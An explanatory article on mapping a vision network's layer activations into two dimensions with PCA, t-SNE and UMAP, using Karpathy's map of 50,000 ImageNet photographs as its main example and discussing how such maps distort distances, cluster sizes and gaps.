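# Maps of what a vision network's layer represents, drawn with its input images

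## How a layer is turned into a map of images

A vision network takes in a picture as an array of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. In a network trained to name objects, the last layer gives a score for every category. Each layer in between outputs a long list of unlabeled numbers that a person can't interpret by reading them. To map one of these layers, a program feeds many pictures through the network, records the layer's list for each picture, and places the lists as points on a flat sheet so that similar lists lie close together. It then draws, at each place, a picture whose list landed there. A viewer can see, for example, that dogs fill one region and ships another, and which pictures lie along the border.

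Researchers have drawn such maps since about 2013, mostly to get ideas about what a layer responds to. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a long review of the methods, compares flat maps of this kind to microscopes and telescopes because they reveal things nobody thought to look for, which a separate test must then confirm. Maps of other kinds of data have exposed duplicated samples and wrong labels in this way. The review also reports that critics liken the maps to tea leaves, because a visual impression is hard to dismiss even when it is wrong.

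Three distances are easy to confuse when reading a map. Map distance is how far apart two images are on the page. Layer distance is how far apart the layer's original lists of numbers for those images are, before they are reduced to two dimensions. The third is how different a person judges the two images to be. These distances need not agree. For example, a husky and a wolf could be a centimetre apart on the map and fairly far apart in the layer, but look nearly the same to a viewer.

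### What a layer outputs

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network now usually called AlexNet, whose sizes make a convenient example. It has eight layers with learned weights and was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using roughly 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images.

Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training and adds up the products. In most of this network's layers, it then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An image's activation vector at a layer is the list of all the layer's unit outputs for that image.

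The first five layers of AlexNet are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of a grid laid over the image, so each filter produces a grid of outputs. The fifth layer has 256 filters and a 13 by 13 grid, which gives 169 positions and 43,264 outputs. One can treat these outputs as a single activation vector of 43,264 numbers for the whole image, or as 169 activation vectors of 256 numbers, one for each position. The next two layers are fully connected and have 4,096 units each. Every unit takes input from every output of the layer before, and the outputs are no longer arranged in a grid. The second of these layers comes just before the 1,000 category scores. An image's activation vector there has 4,096 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

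### Distance between two images in a layer

Once every image is a point, two images have a distance. The straight-line or L2 distance (also called Euclidean) between activation vectors $x$ and $y$ extends Pythagoras to as many dimensions as the layer has units:

$$d_{L2}(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_u (x_u-y_u)^2}$$

Cosine distance ignores how long the two vectors are and looks only at the angle between them:

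$$d_{\cos}(x,y)=1-\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The two measures can disagree about which image is nearest. Suppose a layer had only two units, and image A produced (1, 2), image B (2, 4) and image C (2, 1). C is nearer to A by L2 distance (1.41, against 2.24 for B), but B is nearer by cosine distance (0, against 0.2 for C) because it has the same pattern of activation as A at double the strength. If a program first rescales every vector to length 1, the squared L2 distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank neighbours identically.

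L2 distance also depends on the scale of each unit. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) point out that one unit may range from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, although later layers may give both the same importance. A difference across the full range then adds 1 to the squared distance for the first unit and 100 for the second. They therefore divide each unit's output by its largest absolute value over the dataset before comparing images. This scaling is reasonable but not the only option, and it changes which images count as neighbours.

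*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gave an early demonstration, without a map, that a small distance between images in a layer can indicate similar content. For each of five test photographs, it showed the six training photographs with the smallest L2 distance in the last 4,096-unit layer. The retrieved dogs and elephants stood in a variety of poses, and most were not close to the test photograph pixel by pixel. The paper interpreted small distances as a sign that the network's higher layers treat the images as similar, and every map of a layer relies on this interpretation. The evidence is a handful of rows that a reader checks by eye, and it concerns only the nearest neighbours. It gives no reason to think that a layer distance of 80 means twice the difference in content of a layer distance of 40.

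### Choosing the images, the layer and the points

The mapmaker first picks a dataset, which need not be the one used to train the network. The dataset limits what the map can show. For example, a layer may respond strongly to lighthouses, but a map made from photographs of food will not show this. Subjects with more photographs also tend to take up more of the map.

The choice of layer matters as much. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted successive layers of image classifiers and found that the points became better organised from layer to layer. They also found that a network can shrink or lose the differences between images of the same class along the way.

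Each filter in a convolutional layer outputs a grid of values, one for each position in the image. Comparing the full grids would place a cat in the top left corner far from the same cat in the bottom right. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore summarise each filter's grid by a few numbers. The maximum records the strongest response anywhere, and the mean records how much of a feature the image contains, but the mean can hide how that feature is spread. For example, a filter with 169 positions has a mean of 0.1 whether it outputs 0.1 everywhere or 16.9 at one position and zero at the rest. Adding the standard deviation distinguishes these two cases.

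A point can stand for a whole image or for one position in an image. If it stands for a position, its neighbours are patches with similar content, perhaps eyes or wheels, and the picture drawn at the point should be a patch. A point can also stand for the average of many activation vectors, in which case there may be no image in the dataset that produced exactly that vector. It can stand for a neuron if the neuron is first described by a list of numbers, such as its activation on each image in the dataset. Or it can stand for a concept vector, a direction in the layer's space that a researcher takes to represent one visual concept. Cosine is the natural measure for comparing concept vectors because a direction has no length. Two maps of the same layer can look alike but show different things, depending on what their points stand for.

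### PCA

A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances in a high-dimensional space. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) note in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that eleven points in ten dimensions can all be the same distance from one another, while in two dimensions at most three can. Every projection therefore distorts some distances, and methods differ in what they preserve.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the oldest of the three in common use. It finds the direction in the layer's space along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and uses the two as the axes of the map. With $\bar{x}$ as the mean of the $n$ activation vectors, the calculation starts from the covariance matrix

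$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top$$

The first axis $w_1$ is the unit vector that makes $w^\top S\,w$ as large as possible, and the second, $w_2$, does the same among directions at right angles to it. Both are eigenvectors of $S$. Image $i$ then goes to the map position

$$z_i=\big(w_1\cdot(x_i-\bar{x}),\; w_2\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})\big)$$

PCA projects the points onto the plane where they are most spread out. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so images far apart on a PCA map are at least that far apart in the layer, measured by L2 distance. Images that overlap on the map may still be far apart in the layer along one of the thousands of directions left out.

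The amount a PCA map leaves out varies widely. De Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to vectors of 768 numbers that a language model had produced for 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia. The first two axes held 6.6% of the variance, and the map showed no useful structure. On two sets of measurements from single cells, the first two axes held nearly half. Anyone who publishes a PCA map can report this percentage so that readers know how much of the layer's variance the map covers.

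PCA is also often a first step before another method. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced all their data to 30 dimensions with PCA before running t-SNE, to save time and suppress noise. If PCA first reduces a layer's activations in this way, t-SNE works from approximations of the layer distances.

### t-SNE

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, does not try to reproduce distances. It turns them into similarities, once in the layer and once on the map, and moves the map points around until the two sets of similarities match as well as they can. In the layer, the similarity of image $j$ to image $i$ falls off along a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on $i$:

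$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The division makes the similarities from each image add up to 1, so they are shares of a fixed budget. The width $\sigma_i$ decides how far the budget reaches, and every image has its own. The user controls the widths through one setting, the perplexity:

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i)=2^{H(P_i)},\qquad H(P_i)=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

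Perplexity, as van der Maaten and Hinton define it, is roughly the effective number of neighbours each image has. The user picks a value, typically between 5 and 50, and the program searches for the curve width that gives each image that perplexity. An image in a crowded part of the layer gets a narrow curve and an isolated image gets a wide one, which removes much of the difference between tight and loose groups before the map is drawn. Nextjournal's code tutorial *Image t-SNE* incorrectly explains perplexity as the number of clusters the method fits points around.

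The program next averages the two directions, so that each pair of images has one similarity:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The averaging gives every image a minimum share of the total similarity. Without it, an outlier, which is far from every other image, could have similarities so small that its map position would hardly affect the result.

On the map, where image $i$ sits at $y_i$, the similarity follows a different curve:

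$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has heavy tails: it falls off far more slowly than a Gaussian. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to deal with what they call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius around an image multiplies the available volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, but multiplies the area on a sheet by only 4. If the nearest neighbours sit at the right distance on the sheet, there is far too little room for the images a little further out. A heavy-tailed curve lets those images move well away while their similarity on the sheet still matches the original one, and gaps open up between clusters.

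The mismatch that t-SNE reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Minimizing the cost mainly keeps neighbours together, because separating similar images adds more to it than placing dissimilar ones side by side. If two similar images have $p=0.1$ in the layer but are far apart on the map, with $q=0.001$, the pair adds 0.46 to the cost, using natural logarithms. If the values are swapped, so that two dissimilar images are close together on the map, the pair's own term is −0.005. This second error is penalized only indirectly, because the $q$ values must add up to 1 and a high $q$ for this pair leaves less for the others.

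The map points start as a small random cloud. At each step, each pair of points attracts if its $p$ exceeds its $q$ and repels if $q$ exceeds $p$, until the arrangement settles. Another run may produce a different arrangement, because the cost has many local minima. De Bodt and colleagues note that current programs work better when they start from an informed layout.

The original method compares every image with every other, so 50,000 images require 1.25 billion comparisons. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered it impractical beyond about 10,000 images. *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (van der Maaten, 2014) replaced the full comparison with an approximation whose running time grows as $N \log N$, which made it practical to map millions of points.

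There is decent evidence that images close together in the original data stay close on the flat map. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 images of handwritten digits, using a variant of the method that computed similarities from all 60,000 images in the set. Guessing each digit from its single nearest neighbour gave an error rate of 5.75% on the original pixel values and 5.13% on the map. This test measures only whether neighbours share a label, so a map could do well on it with its clusters arranged in almost any order.

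### Four images at distances 1, 2 and 6

A small calculation shows what happens to images that are not near neighbours. Images B, C and D lie at layer distances 1, 2 and 6 from image A. We set A's width $\sigma$ to 1 instead of searching for it, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Image | Layer distance $d$ from A | $\exp(-d^2/2)$ | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.607 | 0.82 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.18 |
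| D | 6 | 0.000000015 | 0.00000002 |

B has most of A's total similarity, C has almost all the rest, and D has two parts in a hundred million. Doubling D's distance from A to 12 reduces its share to about 7 × 10⁻³², but changes the shares of B and C only in the eighth decimal place.

The averaging step also includes D's similarity to A, but this does not recover the lost distance. D's similarities have a fixed total, so if D has close neighbours, they take up nearly all of it and A gets practically none. If D is an outlier and all its distances double, the perplexity search also doubles D's width, so its similarities stay exactly the same.

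If B is at distance 1 from A on the map, matching A's similarities exactly would require putting C at a distance of about 2.8 and D at about 8,900. The program does not place D that far away, because a term with such a tiny $p$ carries almost no weight. D gets a mild push away from A, and its final position depends mostly on where its own neighbours end up.

If the curve is widened to $\sigma = 3$, D's similarity is 0.07 at distance 6 and 0.0002 at distance 12, so the move now makes a noticeable difference. Raising the perplexity widens the curve, but the similarity still falls to almost zero beyond some distance. t-SNE therefore captures little about how far apart distant concepts are, and a wide gap between the dogs and the ships on a finished map is weak evidence that the dogs are farther from the ships than from the trees in the layer. Tests on data with known distances can measure how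 badly this misleads in practice.

### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is a neighbour embedding method, like t-SNE. It builds a network of links between neighbours and then lays the network out on the sheet (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018, *UMAP*). Its derivation uses some advanced topology, but the calculation is short.

For each image the program finds the $k$ nearest others, where $k$ is the setting `n_neighbors`. It can use L2, cosine or another measure. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from image $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The link from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ gets the weight

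$$w_{i\to j}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

and the program picks $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, however far away it is. Images outside the $k$ nearest get no link from $i$ at all. The two directions then combine into one weight per pair, $w_{ij}=w_{i\to j}+w_{j\to i}-w_{i\to j}w_{j\to i}$.

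The map has a matching curve for a pair at map distance $\|y_i-y_j\|$:

$$v_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+a\,\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b}}$$

The second setting, `min_dist`, fixes the constants $a$ and $b$. The program fits the curve to a target that stays at 1 up to `min_dist` and decays after that. The cost to minimise is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

$$C=\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}}+(1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}}\right]$$

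The first part pulls linked images together, and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. To save time, the program estimates the second part from a random sample of pairs.

For the four images above with $k=3$, the formula gives A's links to B, C and D weights of 1, 0.54 and 0.05. Moving D from 6 to 12 lowers its weight from 0.05 to 0.003. So UMAP's curve is gentler than t-SNE's at width 1, but the cut-off at $k$ neighbours is abrupt. In a dataset of 10,000 images with `n_neighbors` at 15, UMAP finds 15 neighbours for each image and does not distinguish among the remaining 9,984. Any information in the map about the distance from dogs to ships therefore has to come through chains of neighbours.

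A small `n_neighbors` keeps fine detail but tends to break the map into many fragments, while a large one shows the broad arrangement but averages the detail away. `min_dist` controls how tightly points may pack, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic. If one map has dense islands and another has loose clouds, the cause may be different values of `min_dist`.

McInnes and colleagues acknowledge that the axes of a UMAP map have no meaning, whereas those of PCA are directions in the data. They also warn that UMAP can find structure in noise. When they ran it on points drawn at random from a solid cube, which has no clusters, low values of `n_neighbors` still produced patterns.

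They also argue that UMAP keeps more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE does, though it would not be their first choice when that arrangement is the main interest. De Bodt and colleagues see less of a difference between the two. They describe both methods as balancing attraction between neighbours against repulsion between all points, with UMAP's stronger attraction making its clusters more compact. In their comparison on four datasets, t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods best and PCA was among the two best at preserving large-scale structure. None of the datasets consisted of activation vectors from a vision network, so the ranking is only a sensible starting assumption for image maps.

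### Putting pictures on the sheet

Projection gives each of thousands of images two coordinates, which then have to be turned into a display. Most maps show real images from the dataset, called dataset examples, though some use synthetic pictures instead. A dataset example shows the whole photograph without indicating which part affected its position on the map. If a dog on a beach appears among other beaches, the viewer has to infer from the neighbouring images that it was placed there because of the sand.

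The simplest display puts a thumbnail of each image at its own map point. This preserves the map's distances, including its gaps, but thumbnails can overlap. Nextjournal's tutorial draws 1,000 images, each up to 100 pixels on its longer side, on a canvas of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. The thumbnails could cover up to 10 million of the 12 million pixels if they were spread evenly, but they form dense clusters where the images pasted last hide those pasted first. The tutorial's code also stretches each axis separately to fill the canvas, so the same distance on the canvas can represent different map distances horizontally and vertically.

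A nearest-image grid removes the overlap. The program lays a regular grid over the map and fills each cell with the image whose map point is closest. The display is pleasant to browse because no cell is empty and no picture is covered, but it misrepresents density. In a crowded region, many images fall within one cell and most never appear. In an empty region, a cell is filled with an image from some way off, and the same image may fill several cells unless the program forbids it. A wide gap between two clusters therefore looks like an ordinary border between neighbouring pictures. Karpathy, in *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, warns that the corners of his own grid are stretched and over-represented because the map was roughly circular and the grid square. He also made a version in which coloured seams between cells show the L2 distance between adjacent images in the layer, which restores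 some of the distance information that the grid hides.

The third display gives each image its own grid cell, so every image appears exactly once and none overlap. Nextjournal's tutorial does this with a program called RasterFairy, which moves the 1,000 map points onto a grid of 40 by 25 cells and tries to keep neighbours together. The grid doesn't show how dense the points were on the map. A subject with half the images takes up half the sheet, whether its points were tightly clustered or spread out. Adjacent pictures may come from opposite sides of a gap in the map, and the number of cells between two images doesn't measure their distance on it. The tutorial then crops each picture around its centre to fit a tile of 72 by 56 pixels, which may remove the detail that determined the image's position.

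## Karpathy's map of 50,000 ImageNet images

The forerunner of this map was a set of lists in the AlexNet paper. Each list showed a test photograph beside the six training photographs nearest to it in the last hidden layer. The paper contrasted these lists with retrieval by compressed pixel values, which tends to return images with similar edges whether or not they show similar things.

Such a list has an advantage over any map because it comes straight from the layer distances, without a projection. But it covers only the surroundings of a single photograph. The rows of dogs and elephants don't show whether dogs are closer to elephants or to ships in the layer. Every row also has exactly six entries, so a photograph with hundreds of close neighbours looks the same as one whose nearest neighbour is far away. Lists for 50,000 photographs would contain 300,000 retrieved pictures, too many for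 an overview.

### How Karpathy made the map

Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, arranged 50,000 photographs in one map. They were the validation images from ILSVRC 2012, that year's ImageNet contest, and averaged 50 for each of the contest's 1,000 categories. The network was not trained on validation images, so the map shows how the layer responds to new photographs.

He used Caffe, an open-source software library, to run each photograph through a network, and kept the 4,096 outputs of a layer called fc7. He doesn't name the network, but a later Python program for making the same kind of map, *TSNE-Visualization of large dataset images using pre-trained networks in Tensorflow and Keras*, identifies it as Caffe's version of AlexNet. That fits the layer's name and size, since AlexNet's seventh layer has 4,096 units. If so, Karpathy mapped the same layer that the 2012 lists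 came from.

He then used Barnes-Hut t-SNE, a fast version of t-SNE, to place the 50,000 vectors on a plane according to their L2 distances. Karpathy writes that images with similar vectors end up near each other. This is closer to what t-SNE does than his claim that the result "respects" the L2 distances, which is too strong.

Karpathy's page is undated, but *Visualizing Representations*, an essay on maps of network layers, cited the map in January 2015. The page doesn't specify the perplexity or whether he first reduced the vectors with PCA. In his tests of the fast method, van der Maaten always reduced the data to 50 dimensions beforehand. If Karpathy did the same, t-SNE worked from 50 numbers per image instead of 4,096. Karpathy published the raw vectors, the map positions and his drawing code, so anyone can rerun the projection with other settings or calculate the distance between any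 two photographs' vectors.

### Barnes-Hut t-SNE

The original t-SNE compares every pair of images at each step, and a typical run takes 1,000 steps. For 50,000 images, a full table of similarities would have 2.5 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. *Barnes-Hut-SNE* (van der Maaten, 2013) describes a method that avoids most of this work.

His faster version splits the movement of each image into an attraction to images with similar activation vectors and a repulsion from every other image on the sheet, and uses a separate shortcut to compute each.

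To calculate the attraction between images, the program keeps only each image's nearest neighbours in the layer, three times as many as the perplexity. At a perplexity of 30, it keeps 90 of the other 49,999 images. Two images have a similarity of zero unless at least one is among the other's 90 neighbours. The program finds the neighbours with a search tree. Each branching point holds one image and a radius, with the images within that radius on one branch and the rest on the other. The search skips any branch that can't contain a closer neighbour than those already found.

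This shortcut affects how far one can trust the finished map. In the original method, the similarity between a dog image and a ship image was tiny. Here it is usually exactly zero, whether the ship is just beyond the dog's 90 nearest neighbours or much farther away in the layer's representation.

The repulsion uses a method that astronomers developed for simulating the gravity of many bodies. The program divides the sheet into four squares, divides each of those into four, and carries on until no square holds more than one image. For each square, it stores the number of images inside and their average position. To find the push on image $i$, it starts with the largest squares and checks whether each is small and distant enough to pass this condition:

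$$\frac{r_{\text{cell}}}{\|y_i-y_{\text{cell}}\|^2}<\theta$$

Here $r_{\text{cell}}$ is the length of the square's diagonal, $y_{\text{cell}}$ is the average position of the images in it, and $\theta$ is a threshold that the user sets. With $\theta$ at 0.5, a square with a diagonal of 2 passes if its average position is more than 2 units from the image. The program then treats the images in the square as a single point, so it computes one push and multiplies it by the number of images. If the square fails, the program moves on to the smaller squares within it. Setting $\theta$ to 0 restores the full calculation.

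The approximation is good for distant groups. The push from an image at map distance $d$ is proportional to $d/(1+d^2)^2$. Ignoring the constant factor, the pushes from three images in a line at distances 9.8, 10 and 10.2 add up to 0.002945. With all three at distance 10, the total is 0.002941, which is less than 0.2% off.

The running time grows as $N\log N$, so doubling the number of images from 50,000 to 100,000 multiplies it by about 2.1, whereas the full calculation would take four times as long. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of images. Van der Maaten mapped 70,000 handwritten digits in 751 seconds on a laptop with $\theta$ set to 0.5, and wrote that the original method would have taken many days.

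He also checked whether the shortcuts made the map worse. On sets of digits small enough for both methods, guessing a digit from its nearest neighbour on the map was about as accurate with either. He never ran the original on all 70,000 digits because it would have taken too long, so the comparison doesn't cover a dataset as large as Karpathy's.

Large datasets also make the overall layout harder to get right. The points start at random positions, so groups that belong together have to move past thousands of other points to meet. Van der Maaten multiplied all the similarities by 12 for the first 250 steps, which makes the groups very tight and leaves room for them to move. He found that this trick matters more as the dataset grows. The position of a large group on a map of 50,000 images therefore depends partly on how well these early steps went.

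### Photographs at their own positions, or in a grid

Karpathy drew the finished map in two ways, each at three sizes up to 6,000 by 6,000 pixels. One version puts every photograph at its own map position. If the photographs were spread evenly, even the largest canvas would have only 720 pixels for each, a square of about 27 by 27. Any larger thumbnails must overlap, and in a crowded area the viewer can't tell a pile of ten from a pile of a thousand.

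The other version is a nearest-image grid, which leaves out most of the photographs. If each thumbnail were 50 pixels wide, a 4,000-by-4,000-pixel canvas would have 80 rows of 80 cells, or 6,400 in total, enough to show at most 13% of the dataset.

Fitting a round map to a square grid stretches the map at the corners. A circle that just fits inside a square covers 79% of it. The other 21%, or about 1,370 of the 6,400 cells, is in the four corners, where there are no map points. The program still has to put a photograph in each of these cells, and the closest ones are on the rim of the circle. The tip of each corner is about 0.41 of the circle's radius from the rim.

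If the program allows repeats, it fills the corner with the same few rim photographs. If it doesn't, it uses those up and takes others from further in. Either way, a short stretch of the rim gets far more space than its share of the dataset. If t-SNE happened to put flowers at one corner, when it could equally have put them in the middle, a viewer judging by area would overestimate how many the dataset contains.

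Neither version gives the layer distance between two photographs that appear side by side.

### Borders coloured by layer distance

Karpathy's third picture, the 4,000 by 4,000 grid, colours the borders between photographs by the L2 distance between their full fc7 vectors. Bright red means the vectors are far apart, and black means they are close. The positions still come from t-SNE, but the projection can't distort the colours because they are computed directly from the layer's vectors.

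Suppose two photographs of lighthouses share a black border in the grid, and the one on the right shares a bright red border with a photograph of a candle. The two lighthouses are also neighbours in fc7, but the candle is not close to the lighthouse there, so its position in the grid is misleading. A photograph with red borders on all four sides has no close match among the pictures around it. A continuous red line through the grid probably marks the edge between two groups.

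A red border can have several causes. The two photographs may have been far apart on the map before the grid closed the gap between them. Or they may have been close together on the map even though their vectors differ, which is an error of the projection. The version with true positions helps distinguish these two cases because it shows any gap. In crowded regions, the cause may also be that the grid leaves out most photographs, including a picture's nearest neighbour in fc7.

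L2 distance, unlike cosine distance, grows with the strength of the activation. For two vectors at the same angle, the distance is four times as large if both have length 40 than if both have length 10. An area with many red borders could therefore hold photographs that activate fc7 strongly rather than especially varied ones. A second set of borders coloured by cosine distance would show which explanation is right.

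The more serious limitation is that the colours compare only adjacent photographs. An 80-by-80 grid has 12,640 shared borders, while the dataset has 1.25 billion pairs of photographs. The colours can reveal neighbours with very different vectors, but if t-SNE puts two photographs with nearly identical vectors at opposite ends of the sheet, they share no border and the picture doesn't show the error. The colours were still a good idea and needed little computation, since the program calculates only one distance per border once the grid exists.

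### Which images fc7 puts together

Karpathy published the pictures with almost no comment. He didn't name the groups or count how often neighbours belong to the same category. Viewers can draw conclusions most safely about close neighbours. Where many photographs of one subject lie together with dark borders between them, fc7 very likely gives them similar vectors.

Photographs from the same category should group together, since the network learned to give them the same label and fc7 is the last step before the scores. Neighbours from different categories are more interesting, because training rewarded the network for distinguishing a lemon from an orange, for example, but didn't require it to place them closer to each other than to a truck. If lemons and oranges are neighbours in fc7, that similarity is a by-product of training.

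Van der Maaten made a smaller map from a network he trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten labelled classes. He mapped the 1,024 outputs of the network's last convolutional layer. A supplement to van der Maaten (2014) shows this map with the photographs drawn in. Trucks and ships formed clearly separate groups. When he guessed the class of each test photograph from its 11 nearest neighbours on the map, 24.7% of the guesses were wrong, compared with 18.7% for the network itself. Two coordinates per photograph thus kept much of the class information, although Karpathy's dataset has a hundred times as many classes.

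Another of van der Maaten's maps shows 630,420 pictures of house numbers from Google Street View. Most digits formed separate groups, but pictures that were hard to read collected in the centre. Further analysis showed that most of the network's mistakes were in that central area. Image maps suit this kind of use, where the viewer notices an odd region, looks at the pictures in it, and then checks the idea against something other than the map.

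Some groups on the map may come from the pixels rather than the network. Photographs of ships contain a lot of blue and might lie together on a map of raw pixels. *Visualizing Representations* compares handwritten digits before and after one layer of a trained network. The classes are tangled in the pixel values and much better separated in the layer, so the improvement must come from the network. The Python program for maps like Karpathy's can also use raw pixels, so photographs can be compared the same way. Any group that appears in both maps is weak evidence about fc7.

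### The shared feature is left to the viewer

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) says that Karpathy's map gives a global view of a dataset, but that photographs only help a viewer infer which features the network responds to. For example, a viewer who finds a patch full of sailing boats can't tell whether their vectors are similar because of the sails, the water or the large area of sky. The article replaces the photographs with feature visualizations, synthetic images that a program optimizes to produce a chosen activation.

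The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the lists of 2012. It concerns why the boats have similar vectors, not whether they do. Viewers tend to assume, without noticing, that the network grouped these pictures because they show boats, since that is how people would have sorted them. An advantage of photographs is that the network produced these vectors from them, so a researcher can test an explanation by editing the pictures. For example, a program can paint out the water in one photograph and run it through the network again to see whether the new vector stays close to those of the other boats or moves away. This test uses layer distances directly, so it doesn't need a new map.

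The small size of the pictures also makes the map hard to interpret. *Visualizing Representations* argues that a good map needs both an overview and a way to inspect single points. Drawing each image in place provides both for handwritten digits, which are small and simple enough to recognise at a glance. But a photograph shrunk to 27 pixels across loses the texture and background detail that a viewer would need to work out why it was placed there. The essay proposes an interactive map, on which the viewer can select a point to see the original item.

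### Image maps in 2025

Ready-made software can now draw interactive maps of this kind. In *Embedding Atlas*, Ren, Hohman and colleagues present an open-source tool from Apple that uses web technology to draw millions of points in real time. They built it because existing tools made people spend too long preparing and loading data, struggled with large datasets, and couldn't show other information about the items alongside the map without extra software. The tool also finds dense clusters and labels them automatically. InfoQ (2025) reports that the tool uses UMAP for the projection. The article also suggests uses such as inspecting how a model encodes meaning, building similarity-search demos and comparing the vectors from different training runs.

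The last of these uses needs care because two training runs can produce the same distances between images with their units in a different order or the whole arrangement rotated. *Visualizing Representations* therefore recommends comparing the tables of distances between images, which these changes don't affect. Comparing two UMAP layouts side by side works poorly because a group can change position on the map while its neighbours in the layer stay the same.

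Automatic labels save time on a map with millions of points, but the objection about sailing boats still applies. A label such as "boats" describes what a person sees in common among the pictures, but the network may have grouped them by the water.

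## Tests on data whose true distances are known

Researchers can test t-SNE or UMAP on artificial data by placing points at chosen distances and comparing the resulting map with those distances. They can't check Karpathy's map as a whole this way, because nobody knows the correct flat arrangement of its 50,000 photographs.

### Cluster size, gaps and noise

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on small sets of points with known distances, using a range of perplexities. Some of the sets were already two-dimensional, so an accurate map was possible in principle.

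In one of these flat sets, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other. t-SNE drew them at about the same size because it uses a separate curve width for each point, which evens out dense and sparse regions. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* concludes that cluster sizes on such a map mean nothing, and *Sailing in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) lists the same fault for UMAP. On an image map, a thousand nearly identical photographs of mugs could therefore take up as much room as a thousand varied street scenes.

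The maps preserved the gaps between clusters slightly better. In one test, three clusters of 50 points each lay in a plane, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50 the map gave a good idea of this arrangement, but at lower values the three clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tried gave a good result. Clusters in a real dataset vary in their number of points, so a single perplexity may not reproduce all the gaps correctly.

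t-SNE can also show clusters in data that have none. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points at random from one round cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2, the map showed dramatic clumps. At perplexity 30 the points were spread almost evenly, which is a fair picture, since points in such a cloud really are at roughly equal distances from one another. A mapmaker who tunes the perplexity until clear groups appear could easily stop at the wrong map.

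Both methods can also break up a connected shape. In *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) flattened a three-dimensional model of a mammoth, and t-SNE and UMAP separated connected parts of the animal into false clusters. An empty strip on an image map therefore doesn't prove that the layer has a break there. The layer may represent a gradual change, such as a dog seen from the side and then more and more from the front.

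### Why a constant added to every squared distance disappears

These examples show that t-SNE can mislead, but not by how much. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that there is no limit to how much a map can misrepresent the separation between clusters, since the same map can come from strongly separated clusters or from clusters with almost no separation.

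The key step takes one line. Write $d_{ij}$ for the layer distance between images $i$ and $j$, and add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance. At a fixed width $\sigma_i$, the similarity of $j$ to $i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}=p_{j|i}$$

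The factor containing $C$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels, and the similarities at every width are the same as before. The program chooses the width by perplexity, which depends only on the similarities, so the width doesn't change either. t-SNE therefore receives exactly the same table of similarities and can produce the same maps.

In the earlier example with a width of 1, images B and C lay at squared distances 1 and 4 from A and had shares of 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to every squared distance puts them at 101 and 104. All the exponentials shrink by the same factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, so the shares don't change. But the distances go from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, so C is now only 1.015 times as far from A as B is, instead of twice as far.

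A constant like this can arise naturally. If every image gets an extra coordinate of its own, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that image and zero for all the others, the squared distance between any two images grows by $C/2+C/2=C$. Random noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect, because the noise in one image's vector is almost at right angles to the noise in another's. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two clusters, with the number of dimensions rising from 250 to 4,000. The distances became more nearly equal as dimensions were added, but the map hardly changed.

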